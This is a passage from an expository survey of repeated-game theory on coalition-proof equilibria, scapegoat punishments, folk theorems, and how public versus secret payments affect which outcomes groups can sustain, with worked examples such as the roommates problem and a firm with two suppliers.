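(1 − δ) vⱼ(a′) + δ Uⱼ(y) is greater than j's payoff from staying on x, for every j in C and every y in σ(h′).

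A group deviates only if every member would gain under every continuation that the standard allows. The group may deviate at any period of x, and payoffs count from that period onward.

Three properties then describe a satisfactory standard:

- It is *internally stable* if no group dominates a path that the standard accepts.
- It is *externally stable* if, for every path that the standard rejects, some group dominates it.
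- It is *nondiscriminating* if it accepts the same set of paths after every history.

Internal stability means that the standard is consistent, and external stability means that everything it excludes is excluded for a reason. Under a nondiscriminating standard, the players must always choose from the same set, but their choice can depend on the past. For example, they can choose x[1] after player 1 cheats and x[2] after player 2 cheats.

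Greenberg showed that when only single players can deviate, the largest nondiscriminating standard with both kinds of stability consists of the subgame perfect equilibrium paths. He suggested doing the same for groups but worked out only one example, in which the players share a common interest and the only such standard selects the efficient action profile. Decades later, Ali and Liu showed that in general, when groups can deviate, the largest such standard consists of the PCE paths.

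The penal code makes the proof short. Let P be the set of PCE paths, and let z[i] be the worst path in P for player i. Under a nondiscriminating standard, a player gains under every accepted continuation exactly when the player gains under the worst one. So no group dominates a path x if and only if every deviation from x involves some player j with

payoff to j from staying on x ≥ (1 − δ) vⱼ(a′) + δ Uⱼ(z[j]).

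This is the test for a penal code, with z[1], …, z[n] as the punishments. The rest of the proof has three steps:

1. *P is internally stable.* Every path in P passes the test when each player's worst PCE path is the punishment, so no group dominates it.
2. *P is externally stable.* Suppose that no group dominates some path x. Then x passes the test, and so do the punishments z[1], …, z[n], because they are in P. Together they form a penal code, so x is a PCE path. It follows that some group dominates every path outside P.
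3. *P is the largest such set.* Take any other nondiscriminating standard with both properties, and add to its set all the limits of its paths. The enlarged set is compact and still internally stable, so it has a worst path for each player. Any path in the set, together with these worst paths, forms a penal code, which means that the path belongs to P.

This equivalence requires that at least one PCE exist. Matching pennies without randomising has no PCE and no stable nondiscriminating standard. By the third step, a stable set could contain only PCE paths, so it would have to be empty. But an empty set provides no continuation to compare with, so no group dominates any path, and there is no basis for excluding the paths.

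### Should a group expect the worst?

For a single deviator, caution is a mild assumption, because the other players choose what follows and the deviator can't force them to be lenient. If players acted on hope instead, EE forever also couldn't be stable under a nondiscriminating standard at any discount factor. Suppose the standard accepts EE forever after every history, and player 1 cheats once in the hope that EE will follow anyway. Player 1 then expects 3(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 3 − δ, which is always more than the 2 from continuing to play EE.

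Theories of farsighted groups have had a related problem. Dutta and Vohra (2015), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, object that the standard definition lets a chain of moves upset an outcome as long as every group in the chain ends up better off. The groups need not choose their best moves, so the first group may be counting on later groups to make moves that aren't in their interest.

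Caution is harder to justify for a group that can talk, and hardest for the group of all players. In the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, with fines that last ten periods, suppose the normal path is twenty periods of SS followed by EE forever. Each player gets 2δ²⁰, or about 0.243, but could get 2 if both started with EE.

This path is a PCE path. Suppose the pair considers switching to EE in the first period, with player 1 as the scapegoat. Player 1 would get 0.2 from today's cooperation and 0.9 × 0.046 from the long fine, about 0.241 in total. Staying is slightly better, so player 1 refuses. In later periods EE is closer, so player 1 has even more reason to wait. A player who switches to E alone gets −1 today and the fine afterwards, which is worse still.

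Player 2 would get almost 2.6 from the same deviation, by collecting the fine for ten periods. If the two players knew that one of them would have to pay but thought each equally likely, each would expect about 1.4 and they would switch at once. A PCE prevents this by assuming both know in advance that player 1 will pay. Under Greenberg's standard, neither knows who will pay, but each refuses because they might have to, however favourable the odds. Ali and Liu say that their approach rests on rational expectations and not on conservatism, and knowing the scapegoat is a more familiar assumption than ignoring the odds. But both assumptions allow the same paths, so neither gets rid of the twenty wasted periods.

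A test that so many outcomes pass may also do little to predict what will happen. *On credible coalitional deviations by prudent players* concludes that, when farsighted players move from one outcome to another, conservative standards make "vacuous predictions for most natural social environments". The paper proposes a stricter version, which can have the same defect. These settings differ from repeated games, where caution does exclude some paths, such as SS forever, but the example at δ = 0.9 suggests that a similar problem arises there when players are patient.

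Xue keeps the caution but applies it more selectively. Members of a group that leaves somebody out have good reason to plan for the worst outcome, because they can't count on the outsiders to renegotiate. Xue assumes that the outsiders then act separately, and that the group deviates only if it can secure a gain by coordinating its own members. The group of all players has no outsiders, so in Xue's definition of a stable agreement it can move to any subgame perfect path that no smaller group would want to leave.

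With two players, Xue shows that the stable agreements are exactly the subgame perfect paths for which no other subgame perfect path is better for both players. This eliminates the path that begins with twenty periods of SS, since both players prefer EE forever, and neither would deviate from EE on their own if the penalty were severe enough. Xue's rule seems right when all the players can meet and agree on all their future actions. But if they can agree only on today's actions, and everyone already expects a particular scapegoat to be punished tomorrow, player 1 still has good reason to refuse.

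## Which groups can be split and which cannot

A scapegoat refuses to join a deviation because the plan would punish that player with a bad continuation. But some other player must want that continuation to go ahead, or everyone would agree to abandon it. A plan can therefore split a group only if its members' interests differ over some outcomes.

### Two players who always agree

In an example from Ali and Liu, two players always receive the same payoff as each other. Player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses L or R.

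| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

UL is best for both players, but DR is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither can get more than 0 by switching alone. A plan that prescribes DR forever is therefore subgame perfect at every discount factor δ. If δ is at least 1/2, subgame perfect plans can give the players any payoff between 0 and 1 by prescribing UL in some periods and DR in others.

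Groups change this completely. Let w be the lowest payoff that any PCE gives the players, and take a PCE that gives it. The pair can move to UL for one period and get 1 each. Whatever the plan prescribes next is also a PCE, so it gives them at least w. The pair has no reason to deviate only if

w ≥ (1 − δ) · 1 + δw,

which simplifies to w ≥ 1. Every PCE therefore prescribes UL after every history, however patient or impatient the players are.

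Now change a single cell, where ε is a small positive number:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 1, 1 | −ε, ε |
| **Player 1: D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both players still like UL best by a wide margin, yet patient players can now end up with almost nothing. To see where the earlier argument breaks down, let w₁ and w₂ be the lowest PCE payoffs of the two players. If a PCE gives them u₁ and u₂, it can keep the pair from moving to UL only if

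u₁ ≥ (1 − δ) + δw₁ or u₂ ≥ (1 − δ) + δw₂.

Only one of the two inequalities has to hold. When player 1 is at w₁, the inequality for player 1 fails, but player 2 may be getting more than w₂ and so still have something to lose. In the original game, both players reach their lowest payoff together, so neither has a reason to refuse a joint deviation.

A penal code with two punishment paths takes advantage of this:

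- x[1]: UR for m periods, then UL forever.
- x[2]: DR for m periods, then UL forever.

Let q = δᵐ be the weight on the periods after the punishment. Both players get q on x[2]. On x[1], player 1 gets q − ε(1 − q) and player 2 gets q + ε(1 − q). So each player i is worse off on x[i] than on the other path.

The tempting deviation is to skip ahead to UL, and it is most tempting at the start of a path. On x[2], both players have to change action to reach UL. The plan makes player 1 the scapegoat, so x[1] follows, and joining changes player 1's payoff by

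(1 − q)[(1 − δ) − δε].

On x[1], player 2 can reach UL alone by switching to L. The plan then moves to x[2], which changes player 2's payoff by

(1 − q)[(1 − δ) − ε].

Neither player gains if δ ≥ 1/(1 + ε). Player 1 could also deviate from UR by playing D, but this restarts x[1], so it isn't profitable as long as x[1] gives player 1 at least 0. This condition limits how long the punishment can be. No other deviation is profitable.

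With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the punishment can last 46 periods. If the players also follow x[2] as their normal path, each gets about 0.094 instead of the 1 they could have had. The two punishments differ by only 0.1 per period for each player, but that difference lasts 46 periods, while a deviation to UL lasts one.

### Equivalent utilities and the coalitional minmax

Two players cannot be split if they have equivalent utilities, meaning that one player's payoff is always a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Abreu and colleagues had to exclude this case in the individual folk theorem. Such players agree about every sequence of alternatives as well as about single ones. Ali and Liu observe that a plan can split even players who rank all the single alternatives in the same order. Suppose that alternative A pays two players (4, 4), B pays (1, 3) and C pays (0, 0). Both prefer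 A to B and B to C. But player 1 prefers an equal mixture of A and C, which pays (2, 2), to B in every period, while player 2 prefers B. A plan can therefore punish player 1 with B and player 2 with the mixture.

Let C(i) be the group made up of player i and everyone whose utility is equivalent to i's. A player with no such partners is alone in C(i). Player i's coalitional minmax is

m°ᵢ = min over a of [ max over a′ in E(C(i), a) of vᵢ(a′) ],

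where E(C(i), a) is, as before, the set of alternatives that the group can bring about when the default is a. This is the lowest payoff to which a default can hold player i when the whole group responds as well as possible. The ordinary minmax has the same formula with player i alone in place of C(i). A group can always do at least as much as one of its members, so the coalitional minmax is never lower.

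In the common-interest game, the pair can move to UL from any default, so the coalitional minmax is 1, while the ordinary minmax is 0. In the version with ε, the players' utilities are no longer equivalent, and the coalitional and ordinary minmaxes are both 0.

### What patient players can sustain

Let V again be the set of payoff vectors that the players can reach by choosing an alternative or averaging over several. Ali and Liu prove a theorem with two halves:

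1. For every δ, every PCE gives each player i at least m°ᵢ.
2. For every v in V with vᵢ > m°ᵢ for all i, there is a δ* < 1 such that, for every δ between δ* and 1, some PCE gives the players exactly v.

If no two players have equivalent utilities, the payoffs in the second half are the same as in the individual folk theorem. Allowing for group deviations then rules out none of these payoffs when players are patient. In the Roommates Problem, for example, each woman's coalitional minmax is 1, because the other two can always leave her without a roommate. The three can take turns sharing and average 2 each, or live alone in nearly every month and average barely more than 1, even though any two of them would rather share.

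The second half is vacuous when no payoffs lie above the coalitional minmax. This happens in matching pennies when players cannot randomise, because each player's minmax is 1 but the payoffs add up to 0.

### Why aligned players act as one

To prove the first half, suppose that a plan gives player i less than m°ᵢ. The members of C(i) could respond as well as possible to the default in every period from now on. Player i would then get at least m°ᵢ per period, which is more than the plan gives, and the others in C(i) would gain too. But a PCE only has to withstand deviations that last one period, so we still need to find a one-period deviation that is profitable.

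Because of discounting, the distant future has almost no weight, so the group would still gain if it returned to the plan after some large number of periods T. If its last deviation, in period T, is profitable by itself at that point, we have found a profitable single deviation. If not, the group loses nothing by leaving it out, so the first T − 1 deviations are still profitable together. The same reasoning then applies to period T − 1, and so on. Because the total gain is positive, at least one deviation must be profitable by itself.

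The argument depends on the fact that an aligned group loses nothing by leaving out an unprofitable deviation, because if one member would not gain from it, nobody would. This is not true of the two players who trade favours. Player 1 loses by playing Y, but if the pair leaves out that deviation, player 2 has no reason to agree to X.

### How a plan splits everyone else

The second half requires a plan that gives the players v. Ali and Liu adapt Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, in which the other players first hold a deviator to their minmax payoff and then move to an outcome reserved for that deviator. Each aligned group needs its own reserved outcome, which its members like less than v and less than the outcomes reserved for other groups.

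Abreu and colleagues construct such outcomes by averaging payoff vectors about which the players disagree. For each player i, they rank the vectors from worst to best for i, then give the most weight to the worst and the least to the best. They use the same list of weights for every player, so each player does worst in the average designed for them.

In the Roommates Problem, the punishments can be built from the three sharing arrangements, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. To punish Ann, Bella and Carol share half the time, Ann and Carol a third of the time, and Ann and Bella a sixth of the time. Ann averages 5/3, while Bella and Carol average 13/6 each. The outcomes that punish Bella and Carol are the same with the names changed. If the target v is 2 for each woman, these outcomes need no adjustment. In general, one mixes a small amount of these outcomes into the target, so that everybody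 stays above the coalitional minmax.

The plan has three stages:

1. The players follow a path that gives them v. If a coalition deviates, its lowest-numbered member becomes the scapegoat.
2. For L periods, the plan prescribes the alternative that holds the scapegoat's aligned group to its coalitional minmax.
3. The players then move permanently to the outcome reserved for that group.

A deviation in stage 3 leads back to stage 2 with a new scapegoat, again the lowest-numbered deviator. A deviation in stage 2 restarts that stage if only members of the punished group took part. If players outside the group took part, the lowest-numbered of them becomes the new scapegoat.

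Suppose Ann and Bella are due to share, but Bella moves in with Carol. If we number the women alphabetically, Bella is the scapegoat. She lives alone for L months while Ann and Carol share, and then averages 5/3 a month. Carol also deviated, but she gets 3 a month during Bella's punishment and 13/6 afterwards, both more than the 2 she would have had under the original plan.

No coalition gains by deviating if δ is high enough:

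- *In stage 1 or 3,* the scapegoat gets at most one good period, followed by L periods at the minmax and an outcome no better than the current one. As δ approaches 1, the value of the good period disappears.
- *In stage 2, within the punished group,* the members can get no more than their coalitional minmax today, and deviating delays stage 3, which pays them more.
- *In stage 2, with someone from outside that group,* the new scapegoat gives up a reward. During Bella's punishment, for instance, Ann would rather live with Bella than with Carol. But if Ann and Bella move in together, Ann becomes the scapegoat and eventually averages 5/3 instead of 13/6.

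In Fudenberg and Maskin's version, the length of the minmax phase does not depend on δ. Ali and Liu instead choose a number κ between 0 and 1 and set the length L to log κ / log δ, rounded up. This makes the phase longer as players become more patient and keeps δᴸ close to κ, so the punishment always has about the same share of the total weight. They need this because their players have no public lottery and reach averages by alternating over time. Payoffs therefore fluctuate slightly from period to period, and the punishment must outweigh these fluctuations as well as the gain from deviating.

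Before PCE was introduced, Peter DeMarzo used scapegoat strategies in 1992 to prove a similar folk theorem for finitely repeated games, as Ali and Liu acknowledge. His solution concept is defined by induction and based on strong equilibrium. In infinitely repeated games, it differs from PCE, and it yields a comparable folk theorem only for two players.

### Aligned players who cannot coordinate

Aligned players also complicate the theory of individual deviations, but to a lesser degree. Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, dealt with them by defining an effective minmax, which Abreu and colleagues state as

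min over a of [ max over j in C(i) of ( max over a′ⱼ of vᵢ(a′ⱼ, a₋ⱼ) ) ].

In this minmax, only one member of C(i) changes action, the one whose change helps the group most, while everyone else's action stays fixed. Every subgame perfect equilibrium gives player i at least this payoff, and patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above it. The coalitional minmax is often higher because all members of C(i) can change their actions together.

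The table compares the three minmaxes in both versions of the two-player game and in Fudenberg and Maskin's three-player game, where everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The players in the three-player game may randomise.

| | Ordinary minmax | Effective minmax | Coalitional minmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two players, common interest** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Two players, with ε** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
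| **Three players who must match** | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

In the three-player game, if everyone tosses a coin, a player who changes action alone still matches the other two only a quarter of the time, but all three together can agree on an action. In the two-player common-interest game, DR holds both players to 0 at once, and neither can get more by deviating alone. This is why the individual folk theorem needs no assumption about equivalent utilities when there are two players. The assumption does matter for two players if they can deviate together.

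### Punishments that treat everyone alike

Players with different utilities can still have payoffs that rise and fall together if the plan always treats them identically. Ali and Liu consider symmetric games, in which all players have the same actions and swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs. A plan is *strongly symmetric* if it prescribes the same action for everyone after every history, including after deviations. Grim trigger is strongly symmetric, and economists often study such plans because they are easy to analyse.

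Let v̂ be the highest payoff that the players can get by all choosing the same action. A strongly symmetric PCE exists only if some action profile in the core of the stage game gives everyone v̂, and it then pays v̂ after every history. The proof resembles the one for the common-interest game. If x is the lowest payoff that any strongly symmetric PCE gives, the group of all players could move to the best symmetric profile for one period, so

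x ≥ (1 − δ)v̂ + δx,

and therefore x ≥ v̂. Every continuation then pays v̂, so a deviation has no effect on anyone's future. Only a profile that no coalition wants to leave today can survive.

This rules out strongly symmetric PCEs in the prisoner's dilemma at any discount factor, because a single player gains by leaving EE. If a player who shirked while the other made an effort got 1 instead of 3, EE would be in the core, and the only strongly symmetric PCE would prescribe EE after every history.

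It also rules out a common threat among firms. In Abreu's example with low, medium and high output, suppose that the firms answer any deviation from LL with a one-period price war at HH, where each gets −15, and then return to LL, where each gets 10. A firm that refuses to take part in the price war triggers another. This plan is subgame perfect when δ ≥ 3/5. But when a price war is due, the two firms can agree to play LL instead. Even if the plan then prescribes a price war for the next period, each firm gains

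25(1 − δ) − 25δ(1 − δ) = 25(1 − δ)².

The firms gain from skipping a price war at every discount factor, because the worst consequence is having the same price war a period later. They need a punishment that benefits one of them, as the one-period fine does in the prisoner's dilemma.

Strongly symmetric equilibria are inefficient when players observe one another's actions imperfectly, so economists already had a reason to prefer asymmetric punishments in that case. Ali and Liu's result gives a reason to prefer them even when players observe everything.

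### How much disagreement is enough?

Two members of a family, or two subsidiaries of one company, may want nearly the same things, but hardly ever exactly the same things. According to the theorem, the slightest difference in what they want is enough to lower the payoff that patient players can count on from 1 to 0, as in the game with ε. Ali and Liu concede that their conclusion may appear to rest on a "knife-edge" case, but they reply that common-interest games are widely studied, and that alignment also matters when utilities are not equivalent, for instance under strongly symmetric plans or when a group can make secret payments.

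Both replies are reasonable, but we can't infer from them how nearly aligned players would behave. We can't infer it from the theorem either, because it gives no bound on δ*. If δ* is very close to 1 when disagreement is slight, nearly aligned players may behave like aligned ones at any realistic level of patience.

In the game with ε, we can calculate how much patience is necessary. A player's shortfall is how far the player's payoff falls below 1. Let s₁ and s₂ be the largest shortfalls of players 1 and 2 in any PCE. If the pair moves to UL, each player j has no shortfall today and a shortfall of at most sⱼ afterwards. In every PCE, some player j must therefore have a shortfall of at most δsⱼ, or both would gain by moving. Suppose s₁ is positive.

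1. Take a PCE in which player 2 has the shortfall s₂. If s₂ is positive, it is more than δs₂, so it must be player 1 who refuses to move to UL, with a shortfall of at most δs₁. Player 2 never gets less than player 1 in this game, so s₂ ≤ δs₁. If s₂ is 0, this holds anyway.
2. Take a PCE in which player 1 has the shortfall s₁. Now it must be player 2 who refuses, with a shortfall of at most δs₂, and so at most δ²s₁.
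3. At UR, the players' shortfalls are 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and in every other cell they are equal. Player 2's shortfall is therefore always at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) times player 1's.

The last two steps are compatible only if

δ² ≥ (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

If δ is below this threshold, player 1 has no shortfall in any PCE, and the players choose UL forever, as they would with identical interests. With ε = 0.1, this holds for every δ below about 0.904. The penal code with paths x[1] and x[2] works once δ reaches 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and it can then leave both players with payoffs of only about 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the change happens at a δ of about 0.99.

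In this game, a plan can split the pair only if the difference in their interests, ε, is at least roughly 1 − δ, the weight of a single period. If periods are short, so that players can respond to a deviation within days, δ is close to 1 and a slight disagreement is enough to split them. If a response takes years, no plan can split players who agree about nearly everything, even though their utilities are not equivalent.

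## Payments inside the group, public and secret

The other members of a group may lose a great deal if the scapegoat refuses to join a deviation, so they have a reason to offer the scapegoat a payment. In the Roommates Problem, suppose that δ is 0.9 and Bella is due to share with Ann. If Bella moves in with Carol instead, her payoff falls from 2 to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, while Carol's rises from 1 to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9. If Carol also pays Bella 10 units once, the payment has a weight of 0.1, so Bella ends up with 2.2 and Carol with 1.9. Both gain from the move, so the plan that kept Bella with Ann is no longer an equilibrium.

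Ali and Liu add payments between players to their model. In every period, any player can transfer any amount of payoff to any other, and the plan prescribes payments along with an alternative. Players cannot sign contracts about payments in advance. A deviating group chooses its own payments, and the results hold whether outsiders still make their prescribed payments or pay the group nothing. The results do depend on whether outsiders can see the payments that the deviators make to one another.

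### One firm and two suppliers

In Ali and Liu's example, a firm can use up to 10 units of a good per period, each worth $1 to it. Either of two suppliers can produce all 10 units at no cost, so the players have a surplus of $10 to divide. If they meet only once, the firm gets all of it in the core. If either supplier received anything, the firm and the other supplier could trade without it and share that amount.

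Now let the game repeat with δ = 2/3, and let the plan give 4 to the firm and 3 to each supplier. If payments are public, the players can respond as follows when the firm and one supplier deviate:

- If the firm got 4 or more in that period, the players switch to the core division for good, so both suppliers get 0 from then on.
- If the firm got less than 4, they ignore the deviation and return to 4, 3 and 3.

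In the first case, the supplier who joined gets at most 6, for a payoff of 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 0 = 2, which is less than 3. In the second case, the firm loses today and gains nothing later. So in each case, one of them refuses.

The firm wants to trigger the switch to the core, because it would then get 10 in every period. But a supplier who expects to get 0 afterwards will join the deviation only for more than 9 today, which leaves the firm with less than 1. A payment that large makes the firm the scapegoat, so the players ignore the deviation and the firm does not get the switch it paid for.

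If the other supplier can't see how the pair shared its money, the players can't choose between these two responses. Suppose they switch to the core after any deviation. The firm can then hand its partner the entire surplus of 10 today, and their payoffs are

supplier: 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 0 = 10/3, which is more than 3,

firm: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 10 = 20/3, which is more than 4.

Ignoring every deviation fails too, since the pair could take 5.5 and 4.5 today and lose nothing later.

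No other response works either. The pair gets 7 under the plan, which is 3 less than the 10 it can produce. If its members get W between them from the next period on, they can share today's money so that both gain whenever

(1 − δ) · 10 + δW > 7.

To deter them, W must be at most 5.5, which is 4.5 short of the full 10. But they could also deviate from that punishment, so deterring them requires a harsher one with a shortfall of 6.75, and that one requires another with a shortfall of 10.125. Each shortfall is 1/δ times the previous one. The third punishment is impossible because it would put W below 0, and either player can get 0 by refusing to trade. With δ = 0.99, it takes 120 punishments instead of three to reach an impossible one. Each pair must therefore get the full 10, which leaves nothing for the other supplier, and the firm takes everything.

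### Public payments make groups easier to split

One might expect payments to bring a group's interests together, since the winners can compensate the losers. Ali and Liu prove that public payments do the opposite. Let U be the set of payoff vectors that the players can reach by choosing an alternative and redistributing its total payoff in any way, or by averaging over several such outcomes. As before, mᵢ is player i's ordinary minmax payoff. Their Theorem 4 states:

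1. For every δ, every PCE gives each player i at least mᵢ.
2. For every u in U with uᵢ > mᵢ for all i, there is a δ* < 1 such that, for every δ between δ* and 1, some PCE gives the players exactly u.

The coalitional minmax, which protected players with equivalent utilities, no longer applies when players can pay each other. A payment from one such player to another hurts the first and benefits the second, so their interests now differ.

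The common-interest game, in which UL pays both players 1 and every other cell pays both 0, shows how much protection they lose. Without payments, every PCE gives each player 1. With public payments and δ = 0.95, consider these paths:

- x[0]: DR for 45 periods, then UL forever.
- x[1] and x[2]: the same, except that once UL begins, the player named in the brackets pays the other 1/2 in every period.

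Each player gets about 0.099 on x[0], and a punished player gets half of that. Suppose the pair skips ahead to UL at the start of x[0]. The scapegoat is whoever got less today after payments, and that amount can't be more than 1. The scapegoat's payoff is therefore at most 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.050, or about 0.097. This is less than 0.099, so that player refuses to deviate.

The pair might also try to skip ahead during x[1], player 1's punishment. If player 1 gets nothing from the deviation today, the punishment restarts, which only delays its end. If player 1 gets anything, player 2 becomes the scapegoat. Player 2 then gets less than 2 today and x[2] afterwards, a payoff below 0.148, while waiting would give 0.149. No other deviation is profitable, so two players whose actions always benefit them equally can get nothing for 45 periods.

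The general proof also chooses the scapegoat based on payoffs after payments. The plan for games without payments was to punish the lowest-numbered deviator, but with payments the others would know in advance whom to compensate, and there is no limit on how much they could pay. If the scapegoat is the member who got least, that player can't have received more than the group's average, however the members shared the money. This limits the scapegoat's gain from one period, and a patient player will not accept a lasting punishment for it. Payments also make the punishments easy to construct, because the players can take a small amount from the scapegoat in every period and divide it among everyone else.

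### A group that can pay in secret acts as one player

Now suppose that certain groups can make payments that only their members see. Outsiders still observe that the group deviated and which alternative it chose, and the plan may depend only on what everybody observes. Define the group's joint minmax as

M(C) = min over a of [ max over a′ in E(C, a) of Σ vᵢ(a′) ], summed over the members i of C.

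This is the lowest total to which a default can hold the group when its members maximise their combined payoff. In the supplier example, it is 10 for the firm and either supplier. Theorem 5 states:

1. For every δ, every PCE of this kind gives each group C that can pay secretly a total of at least M(C), and each player i at least mᵢ.
2. Patient players can sustain any u in U that gives more than M(C) to each of these groups and more than mᵢ to each player.

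The first half applies the earlier argument about players with equivalent utilities to the group's total. If a plan gives the group less than M(C), some one-period deviation must raise that total. The members can divide the gain so that each is better off, and the division doesn't affect later play because nobody else sees it.

The second half treats each of these groups as an additional player. If one of them deviates, the plan punishes the whole group by lowering its total payoff. If any other group deviates, the plan punishes a single member, as before.

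Ali and Liu note that the first half requires a payment to be worth as much to the recipient as it costs the payer. If part of each payment is lost, a group may be able to raise its total but not make every member better off. The proof also allows payments of any size. Suppose that the firm in the example has no savings and can't borrow, so it can pay its partner at most the 10 they produce today. The supplier then gets at most 10(1 − δ) from a deviation that leads to the core, which is no more than 3 when δ is at least 0.7. Simple reversion would then sustain the split of 4, 3 and 3 even though the payments are secret. The conclusion that patience cannot help therefore requires that deviators can make large payments as well as secret ones.

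### Dividing a dollar when one player has a veto

The same limit on payments matters in the earlier game where three players divide a dollar and player 1 needs one ally to change the division. In the supplement to their paper, Ali and Liu ask whether the players can sustain equal shares if they respond to any deviation by switching to the core, where player 1 gets the whole dollar. An ally who takes the whole dollar today then ends up with 1 − δ, and refuses to deviate if this is at most 1/3, so δ must be at least 2/3. A δ of 1/2 is enough if the response depends on how the deviators shared the dollar, as in the supplier example. The players then switch to the core only if player 1 took at least 1/3, which leaves the ally at most 2/3 today. Otherwise they ignore the deviation.

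With secret payments, equal shares can't be sustained at any δ. At δ = 2/3, for example, player 1 can give player 2 the whole dollar plus 10 cents. Player 2's payoff is then 1.10/3, or about 0.37, and player 1's is −0.10/3 + 2/3, or about 0.63, so both get more than the equal share of 1/3. As δ rises, player 2 demands a larger payment, but player 1 also values the future dollars more and is willing to pay more for them.

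If only players 1 and 2 can pay each other secretly, they get the whole dollar between them in every PCE. If player 1 can also pay player 3 secretly, player 1 takes the whole dollar in every period. Ali and Liu extend this to any number of players, showing that if every smallest group that can impose a division can pay secretly, the players with a veto get everything.

### Public and private wages

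Secret payments are common in labour markets, where a firm may poach a worker on terms only they know. Ali and Liu apply their theorems to Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford's 1982 model. Each firm can hire several workers, each worker can join at most one firm, and anyone without a match gets a payoff of 0.

If everyone can see past wages, patient players can sustain any feasible division that gives each firm and each worker more than 0. If only a firm and its own workers know what it pays, the players can sustain exactly the payoffs in the core, however patient they are. Every firm can then pay any group of workers secretly, so the firm and those workers must together get at least as much as they could produce by themselves. Ali and Liu show that these conditions describe the core. They assume, as Kelso and Crawford did, that a firm doesn't drop a worker merely because other workers have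 become more expensive. This assumption ensures that the core isn't empty, but the result about public wages holds without it.

An example with two firms and three identical workers who care only about pay shows who gains from transparency. The table gives the revenue that a first and second worker would add at each firm in two markets. A third worker would add nothing.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Total surplus | Wage if private | Workers' total | Firms' total |
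|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow decline** | 10, 8 | 9, 7 | 27 | 7 to 8 | 21 to 24 | 3 to 6 |
| **Fast decline** | 10, 4 | 7, 1 | 21 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 12 | 9 to 18 |

In both markets, it is efficient for firm A to hire two workers and firm B one. A private wage can't exceed what A's second worker adds, or A would dismiss that worker. It also can't be lower than what a second worker would add at B, or B would poach one from A. When the value of extra workers declines faster, the firms get more even though there is less to divide. Ali and Liu prove that this holds generally when the first worker is equally valuable in both markets and a further worker would still be worth hiring.

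Public wages let the workers in the second market sustain a higher wage, say 6 each. Firm A's second worker then costs more than the 4 that worker adds, so A would like to keep only one worker and share the saving with them. Let δ be 1/2, and suppose wages fall to 4 for good if A does this and keeps at least its current profit of 2. The remaining worker gets at most 8 today and 4 afterwards, an average of 6, the same as now, and so has no reason to agree. If A keeps less than 2, the others ignore the deviation and A loses. If wages are private, however, A can give the worker all 10 today. The worker then averages 7 and A averages 3, because A earns 6 per period once wages have fallen. Both gain from the deviation, so the wage of 6 collapses.

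Firms can likewise use transparency to keep wages low, by agreeing not to poach one another's workers and threatening a "salary war" if anyone does. Ali and Liu conclude that workers favour transparency if they are plentiful or if the value of extra workers falls quickly, because competition would otherwise keep their wages low. Firms favour it if workers are scarce and the value of extra workers falls slowly. In the example's first market, transparency could raise the workers' total earnings by at most 6, but it could also reduce them to nearly nothing.

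These comparisons show what each side could gain, but public wages make both kinds of agreement possible, and the theorem doesn't predict which one the players will reach. Even in the second market, patient firms could use public wages to pay workers less than 1. The workers have nothing to lose only when they outnumber the useful jobs, since private wages then leave each of them with 0. Transparency can also work through other channels. Ali and Liu cite a 2023 bargaining model by Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson in which it harms workers.

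### What the other players need to know

To punish the right member of a group, the other players may need to know who deviated, what the deviators did and who paid whom. Ali and Liu assume that everyone always knows the first two. Secret payments are therefore enough on their own to reduce the possible outcomes to the core in all three examples.

In many relationships, outsiders learn about a deviation only from the people involved, who may lie. Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, study a long-lived principal who deals with a new agent in every period. The agent chooses effort e at a personal cost c(e). This effort produces e for the principal, who then decides how much to pay the agent. Only the two of them see the effort and the payment, but the agent can send a message to all future agents, who can punish the principal by refusing to work.

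If agents report honestly, these punishments sustain cooperation. For example, if the cost of effort is c(e) = e²/2, the best effort level is 1, which costs the agent 1/2. When δ is at least 1/2, the principal would rather pay an agent 1/2 than get a bad report, and each agent is willing to work for that payment.

But suppose an agent can commit to a threat before receiving payment. The agent does no work and promises a good report in return for 0.49, and a bad report otherwise. A principal who would pay 1/2 to avoid a bad report will pay 0.49, so the agent gains 0.49 this way, compared with a net gain of 0 from working. Barron and Guo prove that, as a result, no agent works and the principal pays nothing in any equilibrium, for any δ. They point to a network of Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and deterred requests for refunds by writing scathing reviews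 of guests who complained.

Ali and Liu see their result on secret payments as consistent with this one. In both models, two players make a deal that outsiders can't see, and the deal undermines a punishment meant to discipline one of them. Barron and Guo show that the same misuse arises if the principal and the agent bargain over the message instead of the agent making a threat.

In Ali and Liu's model, everyone already knows what the deviators did, so public evidence about payments restores the punishments by showing whom to punish. Such evidence usually does not help in Barron and Guo's model, because it can show that the principal paid an agent but not whether the agent had earned the money. Evidence about effort is more useful there, even if it is unreliable. Future agents can then act on a bad report only when the evidence suggests that its author worked, so an agent has to work to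 make the threat of a bad report effective. Agents still earn more than the cost of their effort, because some who shirk will look as if they had worked.

Agents and principals who continue to deal with each other need less outside evidence. In Barron and Guo's model, each pair plays a coordination game after the agent's report. Each player gets v_H if they cooperate and v_L if they don't. The pair can use this game to punish an agent who shirked or a principal who refused to pay for honest work. They can also use it to reward a principal who refused to pay a shirking agent, which makes extortion less profitable. These incentives can support any effort that is no higher than the efficient level and costs no more than 3(v_H − v_L), if the principal is patient enough. If the relationship is worth little to the pair, cooperation remains limited even if outsiders could punish the principal severely.

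## Requiring the group's deviation to be credible itself

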